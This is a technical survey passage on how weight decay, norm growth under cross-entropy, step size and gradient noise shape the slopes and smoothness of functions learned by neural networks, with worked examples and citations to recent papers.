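The reason is geometric. A kink at x with a change in slope of a can be drawn as the arrow a·(1, x), whose length is the penalty on that kink. The kinks at 1 and 2 have the arrows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which add up to (2, 3), the arrow of a single kink of size 2 at x = 1.5. The single arrow is shorter than the other two combined because they point in different directions. Without a penalty on biases, only the first coordinate counts, and the total is 2 either way. For the same reason, if a network fits the four points with kinks at 1.1 and 1.9, decay on the biases pulls the kinks towards each other during the slow drift, while the network continues to fit the points.

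In this example, the penalty is only about 1.2% lower for the function with one kink, and the difference depends on where the data lie. Shifting the inputs left by 1.5, to centre them on zero, changes the penalty to 2 for the one-kink function and 2.24 for the other, a difference of 11%. Shifting the original inputs right by 100 reduces the difference to less than a millionth. Centring the inputs, a common step before training, can therefore affect how strongly decay on the biases favours functions with few kinks.

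Boursier and Flammarion prove that when the norm includes the biases, the smallest-norm interpolant is always unique and has at most n − 1 kinks for n data points. They also prove that it has the fewest kinks of any function that fits the data, provided the data contain no run of six or more consecutive points that all bend in the same direction with no three in a line. Data from a piecewise linear function meet this condition, but data from a parabola may not. In random data with runs of about 35 such points, the smallest-norm interpolant rarely had the fewest kinks, and it could apparently have close to 34 when 17 were enough. For classifiers with two classes and one input, the result about the fewest kinks holds without the condition.

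A function with fewer kinks can still look less smooth. Boursier and Flammarion trained networks with 200 hidden units and a regularisation coefficient of 0.001. When the penalty included the biases, the final function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When it left them out, the kinks were scattered, and the function curved almost smoothly where the first one had a sharp corner. Penalising the biases therefore made the function smoother as measured by the number of kinks, but rougher as measured by the size of the largest. Boursier and Flammarion say it is unclear whether having few kinks helps generalisation, partly because the usual error bounds depend on the weight norm and not on the number of units.

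### Functions of many inputs

With two or more inputs, a hidden unit creates a fold instead of a kink. Its output is flat on one side of a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent, and rises at a constant rate on the other. The fold runs across the whole input space, so changing the network's output in only one small region requires other units to cancel the effect elsewhere.

Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, worked out the representation cost for this case, again with free biases and a free linear term. For a network with finitely many units whose folds all lie in different places, the cost is simply the sum of the changes in slope across the folds. For a smooth function of d inputs, the calculation has three steps:

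1. Choose a direction and integrate the function over each plane perpendicular to it. This is the Radon transform, which also underlies medical CT scans.
2. Differentiate the result d + 1 times with respect to the plane's position.
3. Add up the absolute values over all positions and directions, and multiply by a constant that depends on d.

With one input, each "plane" is a single point and the result is ∫|f''| again. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, the derivative is of order 785, and the result is hard to interpret as smoothness in any ordinary sense.

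The weight norm a function requires can differ greatly from its steepest slope, as a simple bump shows. The bump equals (1 − r²)² at distance r from the origin, up to r = 1, and zero beyond that. Its steepest slope is about 1.54 regardless of the number of inputs. With three inputs, the required norm is about 46, by the formula that Ongie and colleagues derive. With five inputs it is infinite, so networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate the bump arbitrarily well unless their weights grow without limit.

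The weight norm needed to represent a function also depends on the network's depth. The pyramid ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) has a slope of at most 1.41, but it requires an infinite weight norm with one hidden layer. A network with two hidden layers can compute it exactly with a few weights of moderate size. Four units in the first layer produce the two absolute values, and one unit in the second layer subtracts them from 1 and applies the ReLU. A large norm may therefore reflect a mismatch between the function and the architecture, even if the function has no steep slopes.

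A small norm still limits how steep a function can be. Ongie and colleagues prove that the steepest slope is at most the representation cost plus the slope of the linear term, which the cost does not count. They also show that making a bump half as wide, at the same height, doubles its cost. The lowest-cost fit therefore cannot simply put a narrow spike on each training point and stay flat elsewhere. Small weights exclude this kind of overfitting, but a function with a lower cost can still be steeper than one with a higher cost.

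A different norm would make other functions cheap. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* is a recent example.

This 2026 paper studies networks with one hidden layer whose activation function is a power of the ReLU, under a norm that penalizes units less if they are active only in a small region. It proves sharp bounds on the error of minimum-norm interpolants as the training inputs become dense. But no realistic data set is dense in that sense when there are hundreds of input variables.

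### Deep networks and low rank

For deep networks in general, no explicit formula exists for the smallest squared norm of the weights that compute a given function. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) shows that as the number of layers L grows, this smallest squared norm, with biases included, divided by L approaches a value that depends on how many separate numbers must pass from input to output to compute the function.

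A layer that passes on k numbers unchanged needs k weights of 1, so it adds k to the squared norm. A very deep network can compress its input to k numbers in the first few layers, carry them through most of its depth, and compute the output in the last few. The first and last few layers add a fixed amount, so as depth grows, the smallest squared norm per layer that can compute the function tends towards k or less. The smallest possible k is the function's bottleneck rank. Jacot proves that the limit lies between the bottleneck rank and the Jacobian rank, which is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move at any one point.

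In principle, a network can fit any finite training set by reducing each input to a single number. It can project the inputs onto a line on which no two of them coincide, then apply a piecewise linear function with the right value at each point. For this reason, the fit with the smallest weight norm has a rank of approximately 1 when the network is deep enough. In networks with several outputs, the input Jacobian then has one dominant direction, and the amount it stretches every other direction shrinks exponentially with depth.

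The function can still be steep along the direction that remains. If two training inputs land close together on the line but have very different answers, the function must be steep between them. Jacot's bounds imply that the steepest slope of the smallest-norm fit is at most e^(C/2), where C depends on the training data and can be large. The rank can also be too low. If the true function depends on two separate features of the input, a very deep network with the smallest norm may merge them into one. Jacot argues that the smallest-norm fit recovers the true rank within a range of intermediate depths, and that this range grows with the number of training examples.

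El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, connect low rank with stability. A learning method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the network's output on new inputs, and stable methods generalise well under mild assumptions. They prove that a minimum-norm network is stable if its early layers are stable and the next layer has a rank close to 1. They also show that the smallest norm does not guarantee stability by itself. They construct a minimum-norm network whose early layers are stable but are not followed by a layer of rank close to 1, and its output can change substantially when one training example is replaced.

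The positive result is also weak for deep networks. Even in a favourable case, the bound on the change in output contains a factor of order B^(2L), where L is the number of layers and B is an upper bound on the layer norms of some network that fits the data. With B = 2 and ten layers, this factor is about a million.

### Why the product of spectral norms is loose

In *A function space analysis of finite neural networks*, Giryes (2020) proves two upper bounds on slope. One is the bound from the first section, the product of the layers' spectral norms, and the other is a looser bound, the product of their Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

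The proof also shows where the bounds lose accuracy. By the chain rule, the input Jacobian is a product of one matrix per layer. In a ReLU network, each is the layer's weight matrix with the rows of inactive units set to zero. The first bound multiplies the spectral norms of the full weight matrices. It is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and if setting the inactive rows to zero doesn't reduce the Jacobian's norm.

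Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. For positive inputs, the two layers together return their inputs unchanged, so the slope is 1, but the product of their spectral norms is 100. Such errors multiply with depth. If this product overestimates the stretching by a factor of about 6 per layer, then after 50 layers it is too large by roughly 40 orders of magnitude, as large as the gap that Khromov and Singh found for ResNet50.

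The Frobenius norm adds another source of error because it includes every direction that a layer transmits, not just the one it stretches most. If ten layers each pass on ten positive numbers unchanged, the slope and the product of the layers' spectral norms are both 1, but the product of their Frobenius norms is 100,000. Low rank would reduce this error, since the two norms are equal for a matrix of rank 1.

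An alternative is the path norm, which multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output and adds up the results. *On the Banach Spaces Associated with Multi-Layer ReLU Networks* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) shows that it is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant at any depth. Rescaling a hidden unit does not change it. For the pair of identical units in the first section, rescaling raises the spectral product from 2 to 10.1 but leaves the path norm at 2. The path norm can still overestimate the Lipschitz constant, because taking absolute values ignores cancellation between paths.

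### The smallest norm and what training reaches

Most of these theorems describe the fit with the smallest norm and do not show that training finds it. Hanin considers it plausible that gradient descent finds this fit for networks with one input if the decay coefficient falls to zero during training, but leaves this as an open problem. Hanin also notes that, in earlier work, SGD with random noise added to the training answers leads to the same set of functions, so weight decay may not be the only way to reach them.

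Boursier and Flammarion cite a proof by Chistikov, Englert and Lazic that training on a regression task without weight decay sometimes leads to the function with the fewest kinks rather than to the smallest norm. They also report that networks with small initial weights ended up with few kinks whether or not the penalty included the biases. So a function having few kinks doesn't prove that weight decay produced it.

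Small experiments give some reason to think that deeper networks learn the same functions as networks with one hidden layer. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers of 100 units each on the same ten points as before. Each learned a function that, among those fitting the points, needs the smallest weights in a network with one hidden layer. But they used only one data set, and it has one input. A single number is always enough to describe that input, so the effects of rank cannot appear.

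For deep networks with many inputs, it is hard even to check whether weights that fit the data have the smallest possible norm. El Harzli and colleagues point out that the standard mathematical conditions for a minimum also hold at local minima and saddle points, so they assume access to a procedure that returns the global minimum. Weight decay can instead end at a local minimum whose function has none of the properties that these theorems establish.

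## Why weights keep growing without decay

In theory, a classifier's weight norm rises for as long as it is trained without weight decay, because the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. On the second view, this growth does no harm, and the possible improvement in the weights' direction is what matters.

### One weight and one example

Suppose a classifier has the score f(x) = wx and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Its only training example is a positive one at x = 1. Under logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ), and gradient flow gives

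dw/dt = 1/(1 + eʷ).

Starting from w = 0, the solution satisfies w + eʷ = t + 1, so w soon comes very close to ln t. The weight is 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. The slope of the score equals w, so it doubles between those times, while the decision boundary stays at x = 0.

Weight decay stops the growth when it shrinks w as fast as the loss gradient increases it, which happens when 1/(1 + eʷ) = λw. The solution is near w = 5.2 for λ = 0.001 and near w = 7.2 for λ = 0.0001. Even a tiny amount of decay therefore limits the slope, and making the decay ten times weaker raises that limit by only about 2.

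Under squared loss, by contrast, the weight would stop growing once the model fit the data. If the correct output at x = 1 were 1, the weight would approach 1 and stay there.

### How the direction changes

With two weights, the direction of the weight vector can change as well as its norm. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with two positive training examples at (1, 2) and (1, −1). Training starts at (3, −1), which already classifies both correctly. w₁ then grows roughly like ln t, while w₂ settles at about 0.23, where the two examples' gradients with respect to w₂ cancel. The weight vector therefore turns towards the direction (1, 0). For a given norm, this direction makes the smaller of the two scores as large as possible.

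| Time | Slope of the score | Smaller of the two scores | Slope divided by smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 7.56 | 7.33 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.45 | 14.22 | 1.02 |

The score becomes more than four times as steep, but its slope relative to the smaller score falls by about two thirds. In this relative sense, growing weights can make a classifier smoother. The inverse of this relative slope is the distance from the nearest training example to the decision boundary. That distance rises from 0.32 to 0.97 by t = 1,000, but only to 0.98 by t = 1,000,000.

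Lyu and Li prove a much more general version for homogeneous networks of any depth. They assume a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, and a network that at some point reaches a loss low enough to guarantee that it classifies every training example correctly. From then on:

- The weight norm grows without limit, in proportion to (log t)^(1/L).
- A smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls, and its distance from the normalised margin itself shrinks to zero.
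- Any direction that the weights approach in the limit is a stationary point of the margin problem, which is to minimise ½‖θ‖² while keeping every example's gap at 1 or more.

The proof for gradient flow covers ReLU networks, but the proof for finite steps requires a smooth network and small enough steps. The smoothed margin replaces the smallest gap with the logarithm of 1/loss, which is close to the smallest gap once the loss is tiny. Lyu and Li split the movement of the weights into a change in length and a change in direction, and show that any change in direction raises the smoothed margin.

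Under this theorem, the scores grow like log t at every depth, but this growth is harder to see in a plot of the norm when the network is deeper. In a ten-layer network whose direction has nearly settled, every score and every slope doubles when the norm rises by only about 7%.

The margin problem is to find the smallest weights that achieve a given gap, just as weight decay in regression favours the smallest weights that fit the data. Lyu and Li cite a proof by Wei and colleagues that the direction of the best weights under decay approaches the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero. So this view and the previous one differ more about the norm than about the final classifier.

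A stationary point need not be the best solution, however. Lyu and Li note that one can easily construct cases where gradient descent ends with a margin below the maximum. Their theorem also excludes biases, although the normalised margin rose in their experiments with biases too. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the main conclusions to nearly homogeneous networks, including some with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

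The classifier that training favours can also depend on the optimiser. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reviews earlier proofs that, in linear models, each steepest descent method maximises the margin relative to its own norm. For ordinary gradient descent this is the weight norm, but other methods can favour a different classifier.

### A higher margin with a steeper slope

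For a fully connected ReLU network with one output and no biases, the slope cannot exceed the weight norm to the power L. A higher normalised margin therefore lowers an upper limit on the ratio of slope to gap. But this limit is at least as loose as the one given by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, so the actual ratio need not fall, and in some networks it can rise.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu et al., 2023) studies homogeneous networks trained with a small weight decay λ from large initial weights, set to α times a fixed starting point. While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data, and the network behaves almost like a model that is linear in its parameters. Decay meanwhile shrinks the weights roughly as αe^(−λt). Around t = (1/λ) ln α, or about 4,600 for α = 100 and λ = 0.001,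 they become too small for such a tiny change to fit the data. The network soon passes close to a stationary point of the margin-maximization problem. For very large α, this switch is short compared with the time before it.

Their main example is a network that computes

f(x) = Σ (uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ.

This is a linear function of the inputs, with coefficients wₖ = uₖ² − vₖ². Before the switch, training finds the coefficients that maximise the smallest gap relative to the slope, √(Σwₖ²), so no other linear classifier without a bias has a gentler slope for the same smallest gap. After the switch, training favours a large smallest gap relative to Σ|wₖ|, which tends to produce a function that depends on only a few inputs. If training reaches the maximum of this second ratio, as Lyu and colleagues expect, the slope per unit of smallest gap must rise or stay the same. Meanwhile, the normalised margin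 of the weights u and v keeps increasing.

In this model, the late switch to a higher-margin, smoother classifier can raise or lower accuracy on new data, depending on the true rule. In one experiment with 256 training examples, only three of the 100,000 input coordinates mattered, and test accuracy jumped to 100% after the switch. In another, with 32 examples, a wide gap separated the classes along a random direction, and test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly 50% after the switch, which Lyu and colleagues call "misgrokking".

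Lyu and colleagues also argue that the size of the norm cannot by itself explain good generalisation in homogeneous networks, because such a network can represent the same classifiers at any norm. In their account, decay matters because it affects when the weight vector changes direction.

Without weight decay, test accuracy can take extremely long to rise. In one experiment, a two-layer ReLU network learned modular addition, here the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 97. With weight decay of λ = 0.0001, test accuracy jumped after roughly 10⁷ steps. Without decay, it rose slowly from near zero to 100% as the training time t went from about 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Reaching such times required dividing the learning rate by the loss, so that the steps became enormous as the loss approached zero. Lyu and Li had used a similar schedule for convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of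 handwritten digits. After 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the normalised margin was about 0.0012 with the schedule and 0.00018 with a constant learning rate. An ordinary run with a constant learning rate may therefore never come near the limit that the theorem describes.

### When rounding error stops the learning

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice training can stall long before such times. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after small networks fit their training data without decay. They compared each update with the direction that multiplies all the scores by a constant, which they call naïve loss minimisation. In a homogeneous network, this is the direction of the weights themselves. The cosine similarity between the update and this direction, which is 1 for identical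 directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, reached 0.9 in the output layers. Most of the late movement there therefore scaled up the weights, which lowers the loss without changing any decisions.

This growth eventually runs into the limited precision of computer arithmetic. To compute the probability of the correct class, standard software adds 1 to e⁻ᵐ, where m is roughly the gap between the correct score and the others. When m is large enough, e⁻ᵐ is too small to change the sum, so the probability rounds to exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient for the correct score become zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the threshold at a gap of about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. The one-weight classifier would reach these gaps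 at about t = 250, 16 million and 9 × 10¹⁵.

Prieto and colleagues found that collapse stopped useful learning as well as weight growth. On modular addition, test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, which happened sooner in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. When they set the gradients for the correct scores to zero in a network that was still improving, it stopped learning too, which supports the view that collapse causes learning to stop. Replacing the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly prevented collapse, and the networks then generalised even though their norms rose substantially.

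They also designed an optimiser that removes the part of each gradient along the current weights. It sped up generalisation on the small arithmetic tasks, but results on standard tasks were mixed. With ResNet18, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 62.7% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) but fell from 69.3% to 69.0% on ImageNet. Removing growth along the current weights may therefore matter much less when the training data are harder to fit.

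Barron and colleagues ran a cleaner test by correcting the rounding without changing the loss function. They trained a network without decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97. With standard software, test accuracy reached 61%, then fell to 23% when the gaps reached the 32-bit threshold. With the corrected calculation, it kept rising to 85%. In this case, the faulty gradient caused the drop, not the growth of the gaps.

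The sudden fall involves Adam, whose record of the gradients' typical size shrinks once most gradients round to zero. When a few gradients reappear, Adam divides them by this very small number and takes a huge step. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) likewise traces late spikes in the loss to limited precision, and finds that they disappear when the loss calculation alone uses 64-bit arithmetic.

Adam also changes where weight decay stops the growth. Because it divides each gradient by its typical size, its steps stay large as the gradients shrink. They become small only once the gradients fall below ε, a constant that Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Barron and colleagues derive that under AdamW the gaps should level off near ln(1/ε). For ε = 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶ the formula gives 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, and the gaps measured in runs with λ = 1 were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. In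 the one-weight classifier with λ = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, w would stop growing near 22 under AdamW, compared with 5.2 under plain gradient descent, so the same decay coefficient can permit a slope about four times as steep.

Barron and colleagues say that gaps this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training. But they do occur in the very long runs that researchers use to study late training, where they can distort measurements of, for example, robustness, the ability to classify an input correctly after a small, deliberately harmful change. Lyu and Li suggested that longer training might improve robustness, because the normalised margin limits how close a training example can be to the decision boundary, and they measured some improvement on MNIST. Humayun and colleagues later reported large gains in robustness long after networks had fitted their data.

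Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced those gains and found them mostly illusory. The usual attack follows the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change to the input, so it fails when the loss has rounded to zero. Shrinking the scores before the attack restores a usable gradient. Against this stronger attack, a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images was far less robust than it had seemed, and a ResNet18 trained on small photographs classified almost nothing correctly. When they trained the MNIST network in 64-bit arithmetic, the late gain did not appear at all. Some robustness remained in MNIST networks whose training had become unstable, so the gains were not wholly an artefact. Still, large gaps between scores are poor evidence that a classifier's decisions have become more stable.

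### Norm growth in language models

Language models are also trained with cross-entropy. They rarely come close to interpolation during their main training, because many different words can follow the same text, but their weights still grow. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020), Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues examined 104 saved versions of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The weight norm grew almost exactly in proportion to √t in every layer, where t is the number of training steps, though it grew faster in later layers. The norms of smaller transformers, with 38 million parameters, also grew throughout training.

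This is much faster than the logarithmic growth in Lyu and Li's theorem, and the cause appears to be different. If an update is perpendicular to the weights, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖θ_new‖² = ‖θ_old‖² + ‖update‖².

If updates are perpendicular to the weights and have constant length, the squared norm rises by the same amount at every step, so the norm grows like √t. Starting from a norm of 100, ten thousand perpendicular updates of length 1 raise it to 141. In T5, the cosine similarity between updates and weights rose to about 0.15 early on and then fell towards zero, while the length of the updates changed only slowly. Under the same simplified model and T5's learning-rate schedule, updates that pointed along the weights would allow the norm to grow as fast as e^√t. T5's growth therefore looks more like a side effect of taking many steps than a way of widening gaps between scores, unlike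 the growth in the small networks that Prieto and colleagues studied.

Merrill and colleagues also found that the weight vectors of successive T5 checkpoints pointed in almost the same direction, and took this as a sign that the direction converges. This is weak evidence, because a random walk in many dimensions shows the same pattern without converging. Its norm grows like √t and its successive positions become almost parallel, but its direction still turns by about 45 degrees each time the number of steps doubles.

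Growth affects transformers in another way, because they are not exactly homogeneous. Self-attention takes a weighted average over positions in the text, and it computes each position's share of the average from scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give three positions shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. The scores depend on a product of two weight matrices, so doubling both makes the scores four times as large, and the shares become 98%, 2% and 0.03%. As the weights grow further, the share of the highest-scoring position approaches 100%, or is split equally if several positions tie. Merrill and colleagues call the network in this limit saturated, and prove that a network approaches it if all its weights grow without limit at the same rate.

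The researchers measured saturation by multiplying all the weights of trained models by 1,000 and comparing each layer's outputs before and after. In the last layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, 0.65 for RoBERTa, and 1.00 for the small transformers, but near zero for most untrained models. After this scaling, most attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) in the small transformers either attended to about one position or averaged over all the available ones.

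Saturation makes some slopes gentler and others steeper. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and let d be the first position's score minus the second's. Multiplying both scores by ten raises the slope of the first position's share of attention from 0.25 to 2.5 where the scores tie (d = 0), and lowers it from 0.20 to 0.0005 at d = 1. A saturated head is thus almost flat over most inputs and very steep where attention switches from one position to the other. The average slope of a network with such heads could fall while its Lipschitz constant rises. Merrill and colleagues found that attention became more step-like, but they did not measure slopes, so their results don't establish how the whole model's slopes changed.

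Weight decay does not always prevent the growth. In first-epoch tests of small transformers trained with AdamW, norms still rose at a decay of 0.01, a common default, although much larger values stopped the growth. *MuonGS* (2026) reports on models with 160 and 400 million parameters, trained with Muon for 20,000 steps. Without decay, the norm grew considerably more and the models predicted held-out text noticeably worse. With the best decay setting, the norm rose and then declined.

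But larger norms do not always go with worse results. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that in models with about a billion parameters that saw each text only once, removing decay consistently raised the norm but made training converge faster. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues found that stronger decay during the main training phase restrained the attention matrices and had a benefit that appeared only later, when the models gained more from further training on specific tasks. That would fit with saturation being harmful, but stronger decay also changed the models' internal representations and reduced overfitting, so the result does not isolate attention as the cause.

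Weight growth can also slow learning, because an update of fixed length changes the direction of a long weight vector less than that of a short one. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) cites evidence that the loss in language-model training follows the ratio of the learning rate to the weight norm. Muon's poor result without decay could therefore come from steps that had become too small relative to the weights, even if the larger norm did not affect how smooth the function was.

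## How step size and gradient noise limit slopes

On the third view, gradient descent limits the function's slopes even without weight decay. Each update has a finite size, so if the loss curves too sharply around weights that fit the data perfectly, the updates overshoot and move the weights away. Steep functions tend to have high loss curvature, so training should end at less steep ones.

### Where gradient descent can settle

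Suppose the loss depends on one weight w and equals ½hw², where h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.25 and h = 6, the factor is −0.5, so w jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. With h = 8, the factor is −1 and the jumps never shrink. With h = 10, it is −1.5 and w moves farther away. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is at most about 2/η.

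With many weights, the same limit applies to the sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the loss near a minimum is treated as quadratic, gradient descent that starts close to the minimum stays close exactly when the sharpness is at most 2/η. Such minima are called linearly stable.

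The model f(x) = uvx, with u and v positive, shows how the step size η can limit a slope. Take one training example at x = 1 and let the loss be half the squared error. At a perfect fit the sharpness is u² + v², which is at least 2uv, or twice the slope. A fit is stable under gradient descent only if its sharpness is at most 2/η, so the slope of a stable fit cannot exceed 1/η. For η = 0.25, the largest stable slope is 4. If fitting the example requires a slope of 5, every perfect fit has a sharpness of at least 10, which is above the limit of 8, and gradient descent with this step size cannot settle on any of them.

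The limit can also move the weights without changing the final function. Suppose the example requires a slope of 3. The fit u = 3, v = 1 has a sharpness of 10 and is unstable. If training starts just beside it, at (3, 1.01), the output at x = 1 swings more and more widely, reaching about 1.1 and 4.5. Within about 30 steps, the weights settle near (2.25, 1.34), where the sharpness is 6.8. The function is 3x again, but the weight norm has fallen from 3.2 to 2.6 without weight decay.

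Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, extend the slope limit to linear networks with any number of layers L. With the loss used here, a network that computes the best linear fit, with slope s, has a sharpness of at least

L · a · s^(2 − 2/L),

where a is the average squared size of the inputs along the direction of the slope. For a = 1 and η = 0.25, the largest stable slope is 4 with two layers but only about 0.9 with ten. In their experiments, training failed once the step size exceeded the value that this formula predicts. A large step size does not make such a network learn a gentler function that fits equally well, because the best linear fit has a fixed slope. It just prevents the fit.

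The step-size limit also did not always determine the final sharpness. When Marion and Chizat started training from small weights, the final sharpness was close to the smallest possible value whatever the step size. It leveled off at 2/η only when the initial weights were large. They also prove that gradient flow, which has no finite steps, reaches fits with low sharpness from suitable starting points, so low sharpness does not prove that the step size caused it. For small initial weights, gradient flow reaches low sharpness because the layers end up with nearly equal norms that are about as small as the fit allows.

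In many other networks, the sharpness rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. The weights oscillate along the sharpest direction, and this pushes them towards lower sharpness, much as it did in the example with slope 3. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested how this affects different training examples. They trained a network on 10,000 photographs of cars and trucks with squared loss. When the sharpness first reached 2/η, they copied the network and halved the step size for one copy, which took it away from the edge. The copy that stayed at the edge fitted mislabelled and artificially exaggerated images faster than the other copy did, and typical and borderline images more slowly. A single figure for sharpness can therefore hide differences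 in how the limit on sharpness affects different examples.

For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the limit can disappear. In the one-weight classifier of the previous section, with loss ln(1 + e⁻ʷ), the curvature is 0.25 at w = 0 and about 0.00005 at w = 10. It stays far below 8, the threshold for a step size of 0.25, so that step size places no limit on w, which is also the slope of the score. Marion and Chizat cite a proof by Wu and colleagues that gradient descent on linearly separable data with this kind of loss converges for any step size. The third view is therefore much stronger for regression than for the late training of classifiers.

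### From weight gradients to input gradients

Sharpness concerns changes in the weights, while the local slope concerns changes in the input. The first layer connects the two, because it multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the product W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W₁ has norm ‖g‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x has norm at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm. Therefore

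‖input gradient‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖weight gradient‖.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derived this bound and averaged it over the training set, using the smallest input norm for every example. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, proved a version for networks with several outputs. At a perfect fit under squared loss, the average squared weight gradient equals the sum of the curvatures of the loss. Flat minima therefore have small weight gradients, which mean gentle slopes at the training points if W₁ is not large.

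That proviso makes this view depend on weight norms too. In f(x) = uvx, the first-layer weight is v and the full weight gradient at x = 1 has norm √(u² + v²), so stability limits the slope to v√(2/η). Doubling v doubles this bound at the same step size. In a fully connected network that Ma and Ying trained on images of clothing, the norm of W₁ grew from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000 steps and 2.27 after 50,000, so the bound on slopes became 2.2 times looser for the same weight gradients. Ma and Ying point out that the norm had nearly stopped growing by then, and that gradient descent tends to keep the layers balanced, so the first layer is unlikely to grow alone.

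The argument has another gap because linear stability limits the largest curvature, while the bound on slopes depends on the sum of all curvatures. For a network with one output and n training examples, at most n curvatures are nonzero at a perfect fit, so their sum is at most 2n/η. With a step size of η = 0.25, this limits the typical weight gradient to 2.8 for one example, but the limit rises to 283 for 10,000 examples.

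Gradient noise can prevent SGD from settling at a solution where full-batch gradient descent would be stable. Suppose that, at a perfect fit, 99 of 100 examples have zero weight gradient and the other has a weight gradient of norm 10. Full-batch gradient descent averages over the examples, so the sharpness is 100/100 = 1, well below the limit of 8 for a step size of 0.25. If SGD uses one example at a time, each step on the steep example multiplies any deviation along that gradient by 1 − 0.25 × 100 = −24. Steps on the other examples don't reduce the deviation, so training cannot settle there.

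Ma and Ying generalise this effect by requiring higher moments of the deviation to stay bounded, as well as its average. For every weight, stability of order k then implies

average of (∂f/∂w)^(2k) ≤ 2ᵏBᵏ⁻¹/ηᵏ,

where B is the batch size. With k = 1 the batch size drops out. With k = 2, reducing the batch from 100 examples to one makes the limit 100 times stricter. Small batches thus rule out fits in which a few examples have very large gradients, which an average over the whole training set would miss.

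Their experiments agree with the direction of these results. Among many networks trained on images, those with smaller weight gradients also had smaller input gradients. Both tended to be smaller when training used large step sizes and small batches. But this correlation across training settings does not show that stability was the cause, since step size and batch size also affect how far the weights move.

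### The hidden penalty in finite steps

Finite steps can also favour gentle slopes before training reaches the stability limit. Gradient descent follows gradient flow more closely on a modified loss, which adds a penalty on large gradients, than on the original loss. This effect is called implicit gradient regularisation. For the loss ½w² with η = 0.2, one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.8. Over the same time, gradient flow would multiply it by 0.803 on the modified loss and by 0.819 on the original.

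Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, argue that the penalty smooths the function. For SGD and squared loss, it is

(η/4) × average of (error² × ‖weight gradient‖²)

over the training examples. They then relate weight gradients to input gradients through every layer, not just the first, and conclude that the penalty puts pressure on the Dirichlet energy, which is half the average squared local slope. Each layer adds a term to their inequality, so the pressure may increase with depth. But the terms shrink as the layers' norms grow, and Dherin and colleagues expect the link to be strongest early in training, when those norms are small.

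The implicit gradient regularisation penalty contains a factor of error², so it is zero at a perfect fit, however steep the function is. In the uvx model, gradient descent multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²e² at each step, where e is the current error. The two weights became more equal in size during the large oscillations and stopped changing once the error reached zero. The penalty can therefore influence which fit training reaches but, unlike weight decay, it cannot keep smoothing a regression function after the errors have vanished. Its effect continues only if errors persist, as when training oscillates at the edge of stability or the labels contain noise that the network never fits.

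Dherin and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet-18 with small photographs from CIFAR-10. Networks trained with higher learning rates had lower Dirichlet energy, as they predicted. But they measured each network at its highest test accuracy rather than at the same training loss, so some of the difference could come from how closely the networks had fitted the data.

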